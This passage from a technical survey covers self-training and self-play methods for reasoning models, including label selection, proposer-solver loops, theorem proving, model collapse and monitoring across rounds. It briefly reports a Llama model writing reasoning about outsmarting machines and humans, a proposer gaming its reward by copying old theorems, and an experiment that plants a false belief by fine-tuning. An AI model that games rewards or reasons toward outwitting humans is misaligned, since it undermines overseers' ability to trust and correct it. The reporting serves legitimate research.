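None of these changes helps when a large majority of the model's solutions reach the same wrong answer, because the software gives such a vote full weight. Wang and colleagues' method, which makes updates more cautious on uncertain problems, has the same limit, though it matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

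### Buying a few true labels

Outside labels can correct confident mistakes, but how much they help depends heavily on which problems are labeled. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang and colleagues used gold answers for 20% of the training problems. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Base model | Votes only (TTRL) | 20% labelled at random | 20% chosen by CARE | All labelled |
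|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

Labelling a random fifth of the problems brought almost no benefit, because wrong votes on the others still led to collapse. Wang and colleagues' alternative, CARE, uses two small classifiers that learn from the gold answers collected so far. The first uses signals such as the spread of answers and the length of the solutions to estimate whether a vote is right, and CARE trains the model on the votes that look most reliable. For the remaining problems, the second classifier estimates how much a gold answer would change the training signal. CARE requests gold answers where the change would be largest and drops the other problems.

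They measure that change as the distance between the advantages a group of solutions gets from the vote and those it would get from the gold answer. Suppose six of ten solutions share a wrong answer. If three of the others are right, the distance is about 6.0. If none is right, it is about 3.2, because the gold answer would remove the wrong training signal but leave the model no correct solution to learn from. Under this measure, the most useful labels are for problems that the model sometimes solves but usually gets wrong.

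Dropping the doubtful problems matters as much as choosing the right problems to label. Wang and colleagues also tried choosing problems to label by the true distance, but kept the votes on all the others. This method requires knowing every answer in advance, yet on Qwen3-4B it scored 35.0%, below CARE's 37.1%. The methods that chose problems at random or by the model's uncertainty also did better when they trained only on their labelled fifth and ignored the votes.

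## Letting the model write its own problems

CARE uses gold answers for only a fifth of its problems, but someone still has to supply the problems. In proposer-solver training, the model writes those too. A proposer writes a problem, a solver attempts it several times, and a check grades the attempts. Both start from the same base model and learn by reinforcement. The solver earns a reward for right answers, and the proposer earns one for problems of a suitable difficulty, estimated from how often the solver succeeds. As the solver improves, old problems stop earning the proposer a reward, so it has to find harder ones. Researchers have extended the idea from mathematics and programming to games and agents, according to the overview in *LongZero* (2026).

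A problem that a model has just written has no reference answer, so these systems differ mainly in where they get one.

### Absolute Zero's programming puzzles

In Absolute Zero, one model both writes the puzzles and solves them. Each puzzle is built around a program, an input and the output that the program returns. For example, if the program adds up the squares of a list of numbers and the input is 1, 2, 3, the output is 14. Hiding the program, the input or the output gives three types of task.

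| Task | The solver sees | The solver supplies | How Python checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Program and input | The output | Compares it with the real output |
| Abduction | Program and output | An input | Runs the program on it and compares the outputs |
| Induction | Half of a set of input-output pairs, and a short description | A program | Runs it on inputs that include the hidden half |

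In abduction, any input that produces the given output is correct, so 3, 2, 1 is as good an answer as 1, 2, 3 if both produce it. In induction, programs that only list the examples the solver saw fail on the hidden input-output pairs.

Each training step goes as follows.

1. The software shows the model some past triples and asks for a program and an input that differ from them. For induction, it shows an existing program and asks for new inputs and a description.
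2. Python runs the program. The software discards programs that crash, that use certain risky packages, or that give different outputs on two runs.
3. The model attempts the valid tasks, and Python marks the answers.
4. The software works out the rewards for both roles and updates the model.

Zhao and colleagues started the process with a single triple, whose program returns its input unchanged. They say the model could have started without it.

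If the solver succeeds on a fraction $s$ of its attempts at a task, the proposer's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that the solver can still sometimes do, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a task the solver gets right once and 0.5 for a task it gets right four times.

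Absolute Zero trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a programming model, only on programming puzzles, but the model's average on six mathematics tests also rose, from 23.9% to 39.1%. Its average on three programming tests rose from 56.6% to 61.6%. The mean of the two final averages, 50.4%, was 1.8 points higher than that of the best 7-billion-parameter rival trained on problems from people.

That comparison favors Absolute Zero because Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. Starting from the same model, Absolute Zero reached 46.8%, 1.8 points below Open-Reasoner-Zero. That is still a good result for a method that used none of Open-Reasoner-Zero's 57,000 training examples.

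The gain again depended on the base model: 5.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter Coder model, 10.2 for the 7-billion one and 13.2 for the 14-billion one, but only 3.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama model also occasionally wrote alarming reasoning, including an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues conclude that a system that picks its own tasks still needs human oversight.

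### Does training the proposer help?

Zhao and colleagues tried training the model only to solve problems. The model still wrote the problems but was not rewarded for them. The overall score was 45.4%, compared with 46.8% for the full method. Removing other parts of the design lowered the score more, to 43.3% with deduction tasks alone and to 43.8% when the model no longer saw past examples before writing a deduction or abduction task.

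*CompassPlay* (2026) repeats the comparison on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Rewarding the proposer for difficulty gave 56.9% on programming, compared with 55.0% for training the solver alone. On mathematics, the scores were 47.7% and 48.0%, respectively. The solver-only figures come from a single run, so small differences mean little. Still, neither experiment suggests that a difficulty reward adds much.

One explanation is that two problems with the same success rate can teach very different things. CompassPlay therefore rewards a new problem according to how training on it would change the solver. The software computes $g$, the gradient of the solver's loss on a verified solution to the new problem, and $g_{\text{ref}}$, the gradient on 32 gold solutions from the MATH training set. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

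$$r = \frac{\langle g,\, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle}{\|g\|\,\|g_{\text{ref}}\|}$$

For a small training step, the loss on the reference problems falls in proportion to the inner product $\langle g, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle$. Dividing by the gradients' lengths prevents the proposer from increasing its reward just by making $g$ larger.

This reward brought programming to 58.4% and mathematics to 50.4%, but each run used about a third more compute. With equal compute (69 GPU-hours), its lead over the difficulty reward was about 1 point on programming and 0.7 on mathematics. The method also reintroduces worked solutions. The solver never trains on the 32 gold solutions, but they influence what it practises.

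### R-Zero and the majority vote

Running Python can't check the answers to most mathematics questions, because nobody has written programs that compute those answers. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained two copies of a base model in turn, one to write mathematics questions and the other to answer them. It used the second copy's majority answer to each question as the answer key, instead of running code.

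The solver answers each question ten times. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer's reward is

$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

which is 1 when half of the answers agree and 0 when all of them do. The software subtracts a penalty if the question resembles others in its batch. After this training, the proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains on those where the most common answer got between three and seven votes out of ten.

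The solver's votes can split because a question is at the right level for it or because the question is ambiguous, and the proposer earns the same reward either way. The lower limit of three votes removes some of the badly posed questions. But the upper limit removes the questions on which the solver's answers agree, so the solver trains only on questions where some of its answers differ from the majority.

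After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6% to about 49%. With questions from an untrained proposer, it rose only to 45.0%, so training the proposer seems to have helped here. Variety also helped, since removing the penalty for similar questions lowered the average by 3.3 points.

Huang and colleagues then checked the labels on 200 questions from each round against GPT-4o's answers. The middle column of the table shows results for one fixed solver, the version from the end of the first round.

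| Questions from | Fixed solver's accuracy | Accuracy of the majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 59% | 79% |
| Round 2 | 53% | 69% |
| Round 3 | 47% | 63% |

GPT-4o makes mistakes too, so these are rates of agreement with GPT-4o, but the trend is still clear. The proposer did write harder questions, and the vote became less reliable as the questions got harder. By the third round, more than a third of the labels were wrong. In the fourth round, the model's average fell to 46.5%.

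### A few human examples

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) introduce R-Few in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*. It uses a small amount of outside data to stabilize R-Zero. They describe two problems with unguided loops: concept drift, where the model reinforces its own biases and moves away from what is true, and diversity collapse, where it keeps writing the kinds of question it already knows well.

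R-Few gives its proposer between zero and five examples from a small human-labelled pool before it writes each question. With no examples, the proposer can explore freely, as in R-Zero, and with more it stays closer to real questions. The solver trains on both the pool and the new questions, keeping only those of medium difficulty. The pool is 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. The table gives average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

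| Training | Outside material | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 41.9% | 49.9% |
| Absolute Zero | Python executor | 46.9% | 52.8% |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2% | 53.7% |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 examples | 49.9% | 55.1% |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 examples | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| SPICE | A large set of documents | 51.4% | 55.4% |
| General-Reasoner | All 232,000 examples | 54.3% | 56.0% |

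With the larger base model, 5% of the human examples worked as well as all of them, but with the smaller one they fell 3.6 points short. SPICE, which writes each question from a document that contains the answer, did better than R-Few on the smaller model, so documents can anchor the questions as well as human examples can. Yu and colleagues took the scores for SPICE and Absolute Zero from the SPICE paper instead of rerunning the methods.

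The gains on the 4-billion-parameter model are also somewhat inflated. Before training, the model scores 72.6% on GSM8K here but 87.8% in Huang and colleagues' tests. Using the higher score would raise the starting average by 1.7 points.

### Practising on easier theorems

With a proof checker such as Lean, harder problems no longer mean worse labels. The proposer writes only the statement to be proved. A false statement has no proof, so the solver never succeeds and the proposer earns nothing for it. (A statement whose assumptions contradict each other does have a proof, though a worthless one.)

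Bailey and colleagues used this in Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS) to prove as many theorems as possible from a fixed set of 3,323 targets. Three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which DeepSeek had already trained extensively in Lean, serve as solver, proposer and guide. Each round has four steps.

1. For every target theorem that the solver hasn't yet proved, the proposer writes a related theorem that should be easier and should help with the target.
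2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every practice theorem, and Lean checks them.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts.
4. The proposer trains on a reward that multiplies a difficulty score by a quality score from the guide.

The difficulty score is $1-s$, as in Absolute Zero, but it is zero if the solver always fails or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of the batch. The guide, which doesn't change during training, rates the practice theorem's relevance to the target from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and whether it has unnecessary assumptions (1 if so, 0 if not). The quality score is

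$$\max\big(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})\big)$$

with an automatic zero for a complexity of 3 or 4. Suppose the solver proves a practice theorem in two of eight attempts, and the guide gives it 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy. Its reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, before the software rescales the rewards in the batch. A theorem of the same difficulty with a tangled conclusion earns nothing.

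One target concerned the sides of a triangle. Late in training, the proposer wrote a version that assumes an order for the side lengths. This version is a useful stepping stone because a proof of the target can handle each possible order separately.

Bailey and colleagues compared SGS with ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone. They fitted a curve to each method's running total of theorems proved, and the curve for SGS levels off 7% higher. Of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning hadn't proved after 4 million attempts, SGS proved nearly 10% after 8 million. The extra attempts may explain part of that, but SGS was already making steady progress on these theorems early in its run.

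After 6.3 million attempts, SGS had also proved more targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover did with four tries at each. This doesn't make the small model the better prover, because the large one made about 13,000 attempts in total, without training on these theorems. But the result shows that a small model can prove hard theorems by working on easier ones for long enough.

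### How the problems drift

When Bailey and colleagues removed the guide, the proposer wrote more theorems that the solver could train on, yet the solver proved fewer targets. Over 80% of the practice theorems ended up with conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with less than 10% of the targets, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. A convoluted statement earns a high difficulty score because the solver often fails to prove it, even if the solver learns nothing useful from it.

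The guide's measured benefit was small. The fitted curves level off at 67.1% of the targets with the guide and 65.5% without it, and differences below about 1.1 points could be due to the fit. Showing the proposer the unproved targets mattered more. When the proposer had neither the targets nor the guide, the practice theorems were hard but useless, and the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. A proposer that saw the targets but was never trained helped until the solver had learned the kinds of theorem the proposer wrote.

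The solver's proofs can also lose variety. When the solver was trained with CISPO, a method related to GRPO, its proofs quickly became almost identical from one attempt to the next, so it proved each practice theorem either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning.

CompassPlay's reward produced a different kind of drift on the same 3,323 targets. The proposer was given a theorem that the solver had already proved, and its reward was higher if training on the new theorem would push the solver in the same direction as training on the old one. The easiest way to get a higher reward is to write the old theorem again. By round 75, 96% of the new theorems that qualified for a reward were near-copies, many with only the names changed.

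Multiplying the reward by the share of the wording that was new reduced the copying to below 0.5%. With this correction, the solver needed 40% less computing time to prove 2,010 target theorems than it did with a plain difficulty reward. But after 150 rounds it had proved only 21 more theorems (2,031 versus 2,010), and each method was run only once.

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat theorems as a network in which related theorems are linked. They prove that if the network is well connected, a proposer that moves at random between linked theorems is enough to make the set of proved theorems grow exponentially. Real proposers don't move at random, because they favor theorems that earn reward. Chen and Li also propose a measure of diversity to steer the proposer away from artificially complex theorems.

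### Three gates for a false belief

In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (November 2026), Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju report an important exception to the seeming rule that running code is as safe a check as a proof checker. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base to misread "at most n" as "below n". Asked how many of 3, 5, 7, 7 and 9 are at most 7, a model with this misreading answers 2 instead of 4. They then trained the model on its own tasks to see whether the error would go away.

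For each task the model wrote a one-sentence specification, a program to carry it out, and a call that runs the program on particular values. The same model, as solver, saw only the specification and the call, and predicted the result eight times. The software kept the task if between one and seven of the predictions matched the answer key, and trained the model on up to two of the matching solutions. Under these rules, a task can directly correct the misreading only if it passes three gates:

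- **Generation.** The model has to write a task on which the two readings give different answers. A list without the number 7 can't expose a misreading of "at most 7".
- **Key.** The answer key has to contradict the misreading.
- **Passage.** The solver has to reach the key's answer in at least one of its eight tries, or the software drops the task.

In some runs, the key was the output of the model's own program. That program counted the numbers below n, so the key for the list above was 2, and the misreading passed. The program's output agreed with the misreading in all 1,302 tasks that Chauhan and colleagues checked. In other runs, the base model, before fine-tuning, read each specification and wrote its own program, whose output became the key.

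The table shows how often the model answered correctly after three rounds, on test questions where the two readings differ. Strong planting used five times as many examples of the misreading as weak planting, and went through them twice.

| Run | Before the loop | Key from the model's own code | Key from the earlier model's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong planting, first run | 3% | 0% | 58% |
| Strong planting, second run | 3% | 1% | 28% |
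| Weak planting, first run | 5% | 2% | 23% |
| Weak planting, second run | 5% | 3% | 29% |

Chauhan and colleagues point out that the failure with the model's own code was almost inevitable, because the fine-tuning had also taught the model to write the wrong comparison in its programs, which Python then ran correctly every time.

A correct answer key wasn't always enough to fix the model's mistakes. Chauhan and colleagues had also taught the model to count from zero when looking for the k-th smallest number, so that it took 7 to be the 2nd smallest of 3, 5 and 7. In the first round of one run, the independent key was right on 395 of 428 such tasks, but the solver almost never gave the right answer, and only one task got through the filter. After six rounds, the model still made this mistake 96% of the time.

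For "at most", the number of tasks that passed the gate grew gradually. In the fastest run, it rose from 9 in the first round to 38, 76 and then 114 as the solver began to get more tasks right, and accuracy reached 88% after six rounds. These counts are poor predictors of improvement, since the run that started with the fewest accepted tasks improved the most.

Execution worked much better for correcting errors about Python itself. The base model tends to answer that Python rounds 54.5 to 55, but Python rounds it to the nearest even number, 54. On questions that expose this error, the model made it 61% of the time before training. After three rounds of training with answer keys from running the code, that fell to 4% in both runs. Here the solver saw the program and had to predict what it would print, so running the program gave the correct answer.

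### New wrong rules

Training corrected the models' original misreading of "at most" but made a different error more common. Chauhan and colleagues also tested the models on lists that don't contain the limit, where the original misreading gives the right answer. On these lists, the models increasingly counted the next number above the limit as well. One listed 17 among the prices that are at most 16. In the fastest run, the share of answers that were too high rose from 7% to 38% after three rounds and 46% after six. Judged by its most likely answer for each list, the model got 37 of the 50 lists right before training and 23 afterwards. If the test had included only questions that expose the old error, the repair would have looked nearly perfect.

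The training tasks can explain this. In the runs with an independent key, only four of the 10,924 "at most" tasks used a list that didn't contain the limit. Every correction raised the model's count by one, which fits both the true rule and the rule "include the nearest value at or above the limit". The filter also accepted flawed reasoning. In 11% of the accepted solutions that Chauhan and colleagues could analyse, the model listed a value above the limit but still got the right count.

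Similar side effects appeared with Python's remainder operator, `%`. The remainder when −90 is divided by 9 is 0, but on questions like this the models answered 9 in 29% to 38% of samples after training, up from 10%. The evidence is weaker here because a control model that had never trained on the relevant tasks also showed some increase in this error in one run.

When Chauhan and colleagues asked the model for the missing cases, tasks in which the limit doesn't appear in the list, it included the limit in all 2,061 tasks that they could check. Sometimes it instead added a clause to the specification, such as "the cap value itself does not count", which made the misreading correct, so the misreading matched even the independent key. The base model, before fine-tuning, also added such clauses, but it left out the limit in 27% of its tasks. The complete failure therefore came from the fine-tuning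 that planted the misreading, in which every example included the limit.

The experiment is small, with one 4-billion-parameter model, two runs per condition and no more than 466 training examples per round in the "at most" experiments. Its independent key is also more reliable than anyone could expect in practice, because it came from a model that Chauhan and colleagues knew to be free of the planted error. Someone training a real system doesn't know which errors to look for, and a second model may share them. Even the model that wrote these keys sometimes counted the k-th smallest from zero, which spoiled 5% to 34% of the keys for those tasks.

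Executing code checks what the code does, but not whether it answers the question asked. Absolute Zero's deduction and abduction tasks avoid this problem because the program is part of the question. Its induction tasks are more vulnerable because the model writes the description and nothing compares it with the program. If a description used "at most" where the program counted only values below the limit, the hidden examples would reward a misreading of the description. For tasks stated in words, a program written by a different model is a better answer key than the proposer's own. Inspecting the generated inputs is also useful for finding cases that never come up.

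## Repeating the loop and knowing when to stop

Chen and colleagues stopped AlphaMath after its third round. The share of MATH training problems that the tree search solved was still rising, from 83.9% in the first round to 93.7% in the second and 95.6% in the third. But on the test problems, overall accuracy rose only slightly in the third round, and accuracy on the easier ones fell.

The training figure is misleading partly because it counts a problem as solved if any of its ten trees succeeds. Suppose ten trees are worth 100 independent tries. If the success rate per try falls from 90% to 80% on easy problems and rises from 0.5% to 5% on hard ones, the search still solves practically every easy problem, and it solves 99% of the hard ones instead of 39%. The training figure rises even though the model has become less reliable on easy problems. AlphaMath also used the same 15,000 questions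 in every round, so by the third round the model had already trained on correct solutions to most of them and may have partly memorized the answers.

The test results were the better guide to when to stop, but using them this way makes the final test scores slightly too favourable. A separate set of held-out problems would have avoided this.

Gains often shrink after the first rounds, even with a perfect checker. *OptProver* (2026) describes a theorem prover that improved most in its first round of expert iteration and less in each later one. In *ImProver 2* (2026), a model learned to rewrite Lean proofs to be shorter or better organised. It made most of its gains in the first two or three rounds, then stopped improving or got worse.

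### Rare cases vanish first

The best-known warning about repeated self-training came from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They studied models that each train on the previous model's output. Rare cases disappear from the output first, which they call early model collapse. In late collapse, the output has little variety and barely resembles the original data.

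Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose each new model reproduces exactly the proportions in its training set. An outcome with probability $q$ is missing from a set of $M$ samples with probability $(1-q)^M$. With 1,000 samples, a 5% outcome is almost certain to appear, but a 0.1% outcome has a 37% chance of being missing. Once an outcome is missing, no later model can produce it. Shumailov and colleagues show that if the loop continues long enough, only one outcome remains. Limited model size and imperfect training add further errors.

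For reasoning, the rare cases include unusual solution methods. If a method appears in 2% of a model's correct solutions to ten similar problems, and the training set keeps four solutions per problem, the method has a 45% chance of being left out entirely.

A real network doesn't completely forget a method when one training set lacks it. Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of small language models, each on the previous model's version of Wikipedia text. The models got worse at predicting the real text but still learned part of the task. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in every round, the decline was minor. Those runs also made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original text may not explain the whole difference.

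### Keeping old data and checking new data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared adding new data to the old data with replacing the old data. They trained small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on simple children's stories and had each model write the next set of stories. The error on real stories grew each round when the new set replaced the last, but stayed level or fell when they kept every set, including the original stories.

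Having more data was only part of the explanation. The models still got worse, though more slowly, when an equally large set of new stories replaced the old ones. The mathematics of a simpler case, fitting a linear model to its predecessor's output, shows why. The table lists the error from each round in units of the first round's error.

| Training data | Error added in round $i$ | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 100 rounds |
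|---|---|---|---|
| Newest generated data only, fixed amount | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Newest generated data only, growing amount | $1/i$ | 2.93 | 5.19 |
| All data so far, including the original | at most $1/i^2$ | at most 1.55 | at most 1.63 |

The first two totals grow without limit, but the third never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. *Position* (2025) stresses that this holds even though the original data's share of the training set falls towards zero. According to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), a loss of variety is in theory inevitable with full replacement, whatever the model's size. Keeping old data doesn't fully solve the problem, since Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the error still rose slowly in an experiment with image models.

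These results concern models that imitate a body of text, and they apply only partly to reasoning. A loop without annotations has no human solutions to keep. The nearest equivalents are the base model, which STaR returns to before every round of training, and the accepted solutions from earlier rounds.

Such safeguards don't fix a training set with too few hard problems. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster*, ran STaR and ReST-EM with Qwen2.5-1.5B on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They restarted from the base model each round and always included 1,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 in the training data. Accuracy still rose and then fell over five rounds. They attribute the decline to an excess of easy examples. Even the 7-billion-parameter version of the model found no correct solution to more than 500 of the questions in ten tries each.

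They also found that correct solutions can be bad training material. Training on the solutions with the most repetitive steps made the model less accurate and its answers longer. Training on the shortest solutions shortened its answers but also lowered accuracy.

To get more training examples for hard problems, Zhong and colleagues reuse failed solutions. If a solution states the right answer partway through and then abandons it, the software cuts the text at that point and asks the model for its final answer. This takes less compute than sampling again, but the software uses the known correct answer to choose where to cut, so a lucky guess in the middle of bad reasoning can enter the training set.

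An outside check changes the outcome more, because it removes bad samples before the next model learns from them. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses repeated retraining with a checker that can be biased or noisy, and finds that the result depends on the checker's quality.

### Training on everything the model writes

Without any check, self-training has no reason to help. If a model $\pi$ trains on all of its own random samples, the expected direction of the first update is

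$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. This is the formula behind STaR with the reward removed. On average the update does nothing, and any actual change comes from sampling noise or from details of the training procedure.

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tried this on two OLMo-2 models, which are open and have public training data. In each of three rounds, a model wrote a billion tokens of general text and then trained on them. It started each text from nothing, or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, and the average score on six benchmarks. The table shows the range across the three starting methods.

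| Model | Task score before | After three rounds | Perplexity before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 59.9 | 58.4 to 59.0 | 11.04 | 11.84 to 12.01 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 65.3 | 63.1 to 63.6 | 9.61 | 10.07 to 10.24 |

The average task score fell below the starting score in every round of every run. Perplexity improved only once, to 9.32 after one round with the 13B model, but elsewhere the paper lists that run as slightly worse than the base model. Restricting the generated text to a low, middling or high range of perplexity didn't raise the 7B model's score above its starting point either.

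To check that the training settings weren't the cause, they trained the models on a billion tokens of real text from a later stage of OLMo-2's training. This raised the 7B model's score to 60.6 but left the 13B model at 65.3, so for the larger model the comparison shows only that real text did less harm.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement probably comes more from human-designed pipelines that "inject external intelligence" than from the model's own refinement. This is plausible, and answer keys and proof checkers are examples of such outside input. But they studied only the failure of simple self-training and did not test which parts of a successful pipeline mattered.

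Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer a partial counterexample in *The Self-Improvement Paradox*. Their model wrote its own mathematics questions, removed near-duplicates and answered the rest by majority vote. Training on the results improved its mathematical reasoning. The loop used no outside answers, but people had designed the prompt, the removal of duplicates and the vote. The disagreement is partly about whether such design counts as outside intelligence.

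### Rise and collapse in programming

Training can collapse even when an outside check determines the rewards. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5 models on programming problems and rewarded only programs that passed an automatic grader. In one run of the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell to almost zero by step 200. Training with majority-vote rewards can collapse because the labels are wrong, but these rewards came from running the code.

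The run used REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning without GRPO's comparison within each group. Lin then trained models in ten consecutive campaigns of 20 steps, each starting from a model produced by the previous one, and compared several remedies. The table shows average accuracy after the tenth campaign.

| Method | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 4.9% | 11.8% |
| REINFORCE with a memory system | 9.5% | 13.8% |
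| REINFORCE with early stopping | 8.2% | 22.2% |
| GRPO | 6.8% | 20.7% |
| GRPO with early stopping | not reported | 17.0% |

The memory system (called CARE, like the unrelated method for choosing which problems to label) compares each campaign's final accuracy with its peak, then continues as before, tries a shorter campaign or rejects the result. It relies on Gemini to propose and assess training strategies, so an outside model partly controls the process. Early stopping is simpler. Each campaign starts from the previous campaign's best checkpoint and runs for only three steps more than that campaign took to reach its peak.

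The memory system roughly doubled the small model's final accuracy but made no clear difference to the larger model, which did better with early stopping. Lin suggests that the small model's scores are too noisy for a rule that reacts to individual steps. That explanation is tentative, because each entry rests on only three to five runs and the small model's accuracy was similar under the two remedies (8.2% and 9.5%).

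None of the 7B averages reached the 25% that the model scored before training. But results depended heavily on the test. On a different set of Python problems, the 7B model averaged 41.5% after five campaigns of plain REINFORCE, ahead of an untrained 32B model at 34.2%.

The collapses were abrupt, with about 78% of the fall from peak to end typically happening in a single step, usually late in the campaign. GRPO didn't prevent these falls, but with it, more of each campaign's gains carried over to the next. Even with GRPO and early stopping together, one run that had held at about 33% dropped to zero in its final campaign.

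A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't help either. Going back to an earlier checkpoint worked better. After twenty more steps, the run restarted from step 50 of the long run ended at 81%, and the one restarted from step 150 ended at zero.

Lin argues that training narrows the model to a few patterns that earn rewards and overwrites its broader programming knowledge. This explanation fits the results, but Lin tracked only accuracy during training and so did not observe the narrowing directly. The small training sets, with 50 problems per campaign, may also have contributed to the results.

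### Progress over dozens of rounds

Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL*, kept the theorem prover BFS-Prover-V2 improving for dozens of rounds as it attempted to prove about 3 million Lean statements. On miniF2F, a set of school competition problems, the 7B version proved 82.4%, compared with 73.0% for its predecessor, and a 32B version proved 86.1%. These scores are totals over many attempts, so some of the improvement may come from extra search. The system's best-known score, 95.1%, also depends on Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide each theorem into smaller goals.

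In a normal round, the prover searches for proofs and trains on individual proof steps from the successful ones. The software first drops the steps that the model found most predictable, which teach it little, and the most surprising ones, which are often needlessly complicated. When progress stalls, Xin and colleagues do a reset:

1. The current prover solves all the past problems again, often finding shorter proofs.
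2. A stricter version of the filter discards much more of the data.
3. The remaining proof steps replace the old training set.
4. A fresh model, starting from a general pre-trained checkpoint, trains on the new set.

Accuracy dips after a reset and then rises above its previous peak. Xin and colleagues think the old model had settled into a narrow style of proof and the new one explores more widely. They do not report a matching run without resets, so it isn't clear how much of the later progress depends on the resets.

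This method works even though it replaces its data, which is risky according to collapse theory. This is probably because Lean checks every proof and the prover returns to the full range of past problems, so the new data are cleaner and still cover as wide a range of theorems. The large supply of unsolved statements also matters. AlphaMath's search, by comparison, had nearly run out of problems to solve by its third round.

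NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long training run in which most tasks had no proof checker. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and following instructions. The model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so this isn't self-training from scratch. The report gives average gains of 14.7% on mathematics and 13.9% on programming.

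NVIDIA's researchers penalised the model for moving away from a reference model, and they had to intervene repeatedly during the run. When scores on programming contests fell sharply late in the first stage, they restored progress by resetting the reference model and the optimiser (the software that carries out the updates). Later, solutions suddenly became longer because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop, so the researchers began penalising unfinished solutions. Unlike Lin, they found the penalty for moving away from the reference useful, but it was 500 times weaker than Lin's fixed penalty, and they kept updating the reference.

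### What to log each round

No one has tested the following set of measurements as a whole, but each responds to a failure that researchers have seen.

| Measurement | Warning sign | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out problems, by difficulty | Easy problems get worse while the total rises | The model is losing abilities it had |
| Pass@1 and pass@64 on the same problems | Pass@1 rises and pass@64 falls | The model is relying on fewer approaches |
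| Distinct correct solutions per problem, from a fixed number of samples | The count falls while accuracy holds | The training set repeats the same methods |
| Share of groups with both right and wrong answers | The share shrinks | Problems have become too easy, or the model fails them all |
| 50 accepted solutions, read by hand | More right answers have wrong steps | The check is too weak |
| Solution length and share left unfinished | Either jumps suddenly | The model is repeating itself |

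The share of mixed groups needs a second number that separates groups whose solutions are all correct from groups whose solutions are all wrong. All-correct groups call for harder problems, while all-wrong groups may mean that the model has collapsed. Half of the solutions read by hand should come from problems that the model rarely solves, since correct answers with bad reasoning are most common there.

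Small changes in these numbers may be noise. With 100 held-out problems in a difficulty band and accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about 5 points, so a 3-point drop is no reason to stop. With 500 problems, the standard error is about 2 points. Reading 50 solutions by hand is enough to detect a rise in the share of flawed ones from 10% to 40%, but not from 10% to 15%.

Reinforcement learning needs checks within a round too. Because most of the fall in Lin's runs typically came in a single step, a test every 50 steps could miss both the peak and the fall. Saving a checkpoint every few steps takes few extra resources and protects against losing the best model.

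### Restart, mix, add or stop

After a sudden collapse, the best response is to go back to the last good checkpoint. Continuing from the damaged model mostly wastes compute.

Restarting from the base model suits a problem that develops more slowly, in which accuracy has levelled off and the number of distinct solutions is falling. It removes habits the model picked up in earlier rounds but keeps the accepted solutions. Singh and colleagues got better results on HumanEval by restarting than by continuing, which also supports a restart when scores outside the training subject are falling. However, a restart requires a full round of training, and if the accepted solutions lack variety, the new model will learn the same habits again.

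If accuracy on easy problems is falling, the natural remedy is to add accepted solutions from earlier rounds to the training data, with a limit per problem so that easy problems don't dominate. Solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning should be left out. Chen and colleagues could have tried this when AlphaMath's accuracy on easier problems fell. The evidence for this remedy comes mainly from models trained to imitate text, so it is worth trying on a small scale first.

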